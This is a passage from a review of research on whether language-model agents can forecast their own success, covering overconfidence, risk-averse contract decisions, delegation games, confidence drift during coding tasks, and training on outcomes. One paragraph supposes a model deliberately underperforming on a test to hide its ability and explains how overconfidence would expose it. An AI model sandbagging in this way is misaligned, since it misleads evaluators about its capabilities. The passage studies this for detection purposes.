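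The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also improved, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Every model remained overconfident and still put its average chance of success above 50% after failing half of the tasks in its record. The prompt had told the models to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence, so those that improved were partly following an instruction.

A general sense of difficulty also helps more than self-knowledge on these contracts, because Barkan and colleagues drew them from 271 tasks that all the models in the original group had solved and 193 that none had solved.

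### Sensible decisions from wrong forecasts

Barkan and colleagues then checked whether the decisions made sense given the forecasts. They found that each model mostly accepted a contract when its stated chance was above some threshold and declined when it was below. At the threshold, a rational contractor with a profit of $w$ dollars would be indifferent between the two choices:

$$p_T\,u(w+1) + (1-p_T)\,u(w-1) = u(w)$$

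Here $p_T$ is the threshold and $u(w)$ is how much the contractor values having $w$ dollars. Suppose a model that has earned nothing so far accepts a contract only when its confidence is above 70%. Setting $u(0)=0$ and $u(1)=1$ gives $u(-1) = -0.7/0.3 \approx -2.3$, so losing a dollar counts for more than twice as much as gaining one. All the models were cautious in this way, so a small drop in confidence could cause a large drop in accepted contracts.

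If this is right, confidence causes errors independently of ability and judgement about risk. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of succeeding at a contract, forecasts 80% and accepts any contract when its forecast is above 70%. It loses 20 cents on average. If it had forecast 40%, it would have declined and lost nothing, with the same programming ability and the same 70% threshold.

The evidence for rational decisions is weaker than it looks. The calculated $u$ always rises with profit, which Barkan and colleagues count in the models' favour, but the equation guarantees this for any thresholds between 0 and 100%. They also chose the thresholds that best fitted each model's decisions, and if a model accepts 95% of contracts, a threshold of zero matches 95% of its decisions. Each model wrote its forecast and decision on the same line, so the decision may simply have agreed with the number just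 before it. The models' choices clearly matched their stated numbers, but it is harder to tell whether both came from one internal estimate.

Overconfidence can also interfere with deception. Suppose a model wants to hide its ability by scoring 50 on a 100-question test. It can solve 70 questions but believes it can solve 90, so it deliberately fails 40 of those 90. Of the 50 it tries to get right, it will solve only about 39. Barkan and colleagues expect shortfalls like this to be large enough to detect in current models.

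### Choices without a stated number

Christopher Ackerman's *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* measures models' confidence through their choices instead of asking them to state it as a number. In the Delegate Game, a model sees how a teammate did on other questions, then tries to get the highest team score by answering each new question itself or passing it to the teammate. If each gets 60% right and their mistakes are unrelated, passing questions on at random leaves the team at 60%, while passing on exactly the questions the model would get wrong would raise the team to 84%.

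Ackerman correlated each model's choices with its results on the same questions in an earlier test, after adjusting for surface signs of difficulty. Across 17 models and four question sets, the correlation never exceeded 0.3, but it reached nearly 0.5 when he used the spread of the model's answer probabilities instead of its results. Newer models did better on most sets. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet's team scored higher than the better of its two members alone, by 5.4 points on one set and 8.6 on another.

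Some failures came from habits that have little to do with self-knowledge. OpenAI's models were especially reluctant to pass questions to a teammate, and some models held back even when the teammate had made no mistakes. In the interim report *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, Grok 3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash instead passed too many. The same pattern appeared when there was no teammate and the model could only skip a question, so misjudging the teammate can't explain it. Models also relied on misleading cues. Several were more likely to pass questions with numerical answers, although they were better than average at those.

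Forecasting one's own conduct also requires knowing what one would do, which is the subject of Ackerman's Second Chance Game. The model sees a question from the earlier test and reads that its previous answer was wrong, but it doesn't see that answer. To avoid repeating it, the model has to work out what it would have said. Because any change of wording can alter an answer, Ackerman also ran a version in which the earlier answer was merely "lost in transmission". He scored each model by

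$$\text{lift} = \frac{c_{\text{game}} - c_{\text{neutral}}}{1 - c_{\text{neutral}}}$$

where $c$ is the share of answers that changed. A model that changes 44% of its answers in the game and 20% in the neutral version scores 0.3. Even the best models changed their answers only about half as often as they should have. For GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, Ackerman could rule out simpler strategies, such as picking at random or adding noise, on both sets of questions. The models that did best here were not the ones that did best at delegating, so predicting an answer and judging whether it is right may be separate skills.

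Both games use single questions, so they can't show whether a model can foresee how 50 steps of work will end.

### Forecasts that drift during the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, the agent estimated its chance of solving the task. All ten were overconfident, and the Claude Sonnet models became more so as they worked. The Sonnet models' confidence rose early on tasks they went on to solve, which made their forecasts more informative at first. It then gradually rose on tasks they went on to fail too, and the AUROC fell below its starting value. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model at the tasks, became much less overconfident.

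Reasoning models did no better than the others. Some of the overconfidence may come from the test itself, since OpenAI's later audit implies that at least about 82 of the 500 tasks have checks that reject correct repairs. But faulty checks can't explain the upward drift, because they are the same at every step.

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks from another set, SWE-bench Pro. One copy of a model did the work and a separate copy estimated the chance of success. Before the work started, the second copy could read the project's files but not run anything. Partway through, it saw the work so far, and afterwards it reviewed the finished repair. In a final version, the researchers told it to search for bugs before giving an estimate. The table shows the average estimates, some of them rounded.

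| Model | Actual success | Before | A quarter through | Three quarters through | After | After, looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

Kaddour and colleagues highlight that Gemini, reviewing its work afterwards, estimated a 77% success rate when the actual rate was 22%. Its forecasts beforehand were even worse, averaging 99% and barely differing between tasks.

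Here the estimates fell during the work, whereas the Sonnet models' estimates rose. The drop was almost useless as a warning of failure, though in a person we might take it as a sign that they had noticed trouble. Claude's estimate fell by 46 points on attempts that succeeded and by 38 on those that failed. A reviewer looking at half-finished work may see missing pieces whether or not the agent will go on to supply them.

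Seeing the finished repair didn't help much either. The AUROC was between 0.53 and 0.64 before the work and between 0.51 and 0.58 after it. With only 100 tasks, the drop could be chance, though it occurred for all three models. In one case, the reviewer gave a 45% chance of success beforehand because the agent might not find the name of a setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a plausible-looking repair, but the repair failed.

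Telling the models to look for bugs reduced calibration error for all three, from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. On one task, a reviewer without this instruction gave a reasonable-looking one-line change an 85% chance of being correct. A reviewer told to look for bugs gave it 25%, because it correctly noticed that another part of the program would still leave the new field out.

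For GPT, though, the instruction lowered estimates by about the same amount on good repairs (11 points) as on bad ones (12), so its calibration improved but its discrimination did not. Rescaling GPT's ordinary estimates to match known results reduced its calibration error to 0.01, far below what bug hunting achieved. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on bad repairs and 5 on good ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that the reviewers found real faults, but neither difference was statistically significant. Bug hunting also cost more than twice as much per task.

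Asking several models doesn't solve the problem. Before work began, the three models agreed 87% of the time on whether a task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

In agents that search the web, by contrast, stated confidence predicted success much better at the last step than earlier. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five open models answer difficult research questions and state their confidence at every step. At the last step, this confidence separated successes from failures with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any token-probability measure had an AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

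Li and colleagues' explanation is that agents often abandon one line of search for another. On BrowseComp, a set of questions about hard-to-find facts, 87% of attempts contained at least one such switch. One agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It reported 70% confidence in a search for ambassadors, which it dropped after getting nowhere. It found the man only after adding the Nobel Prize to the search. Confidence reported before the last switch had almost no relation to success, while confidence reported afterwards had a moderate one, even among questions of similar difficulty.

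The final estimates may have been better than those for the repairs because an answer to a research question can often be checked against the question itself. An agent can look up whether its candidate was a headmaster and an ambassador, while a reviewer who can't run a program has to judge it by reading. Li and colleagues found that letting an agent finish, then starting again if its final confidence was low, worked better than interrupting it halfway.

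### Training on how attempts end

All these forecasts came from prompting. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to make them in text-based environments, including ones for household chores (ALFWorld), adventure games (TextWorld) and online shopping (WebShop). At each step, the agent stated its chance of success, and a Brier reward scored that estimate against the outcome of the whole attempt.

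Testing such an agent is tricky because failed attempts tend to run longer. Suppose one attempt succeeds after 10 steps and another fails after 50. A rule that ignores the task and just gives lower confidence at each later step would have an AUROC of 0.90 over these 60 steps. Hathidara therefore compared the agent with predictors that had no access to its confidence. On recorded attempts, one that used only the step number and the length of the output was better than the trained agent in two of the three worlds:

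| World | Confidence before training | Confidence after training | Step number and output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

After Hathidara removed what step number and length could explain, the trained agent's confidence still had an AUROC between 0.63 and 0.81, while the untrained agent's was close to chance.

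The fairest comparison uses only the first three steps, where the step number hardly helps predict success. When the agent trained on its own live attempts in ALFWorld, the AUROC for those steps rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the version of the reward. Its success rate stayed at about 20%, so this is another case where confidence changed with almost no change in competence. The calibration error over all steps fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, but much of that came from the agent becoming more pessimistic. Its average confidence fell from 48% to between 8% and 16%, closer to the 6% of steps that belonged to successful attempts.

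Hathidara also asked whether the agent had learned to tell which tasks it would fail or which attempts were going badly. When successful attempts were compared only with failed attempts at the same ALFWorld task, the AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it. No version met the criterion Hathidara had set in advance for this measure. The agent had mainly learned which tasks it tended to fail, and it expressed this from the first step. In TextWorld, it got better at telling successful and failed attempts apart early on, but its success rate also rose, from 15% to 26%.

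### Whether stronger agents forecast better

A direct comparison from October 2026 seems to say that they do. Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, asked three models to forecast their success on command-line tasks from the description alone, then measured it over 32 attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 is one of the strongest open models, Qwen3.5-9B is small, and Tmax-9B is a version of Qwen3.5-9B with further training on such tasks. These are the results on the easier of two sets, with forecasts calculated from the published gaps:

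| Model | Actual success | Average forecast | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 73% | 86% | 13 points |
| Tmax-9B | 55% | 77% | 22 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42% | 80% | 38 points |

GLM is less overconfident mainly because it succeeds more often. The forecasts differ by nine points and the success rates by 31. The extra training that produced Tmax cut overconfidence by 16 points, of which 13 came from solving more tasks and about three from lower forecasts. On one task, GLM and Qwen both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM solved it in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen in none.

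GLM also had the best Brier score of the three, at 0.21. But a model that succeeds 73% of the time would score 0.20 or lower by forecasting 73% for every task, so GLM's individual forecasts were no more accurate than always predicting its average success rate.

Other comparisons are mixed. Among the five models Li and colleagues tested, the largest, Kimi K2.6, had the lowest average AUROC at the last step (0.80), while the smallest, with 27 billion weights, had 0.86. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) asked six smaller models and three frontier models to predict their own behaviour on tests that included capability and flattery. The frontier models were not detectably better, and their predictions fitted the smaller models' behaviour about as well as their own. In contrast, Ackerman found a trend towards better delegation in newer models, and Barkan and colleagues found improvement across Claude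 models in their first experiment.

None of these comparisons includes GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5. The newest leading closed models with published forecasts here are the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested, which solved between 22% and 35% of their tasks. A newer model that made the same forecasts but solved more of those tasks would be less overconfident.
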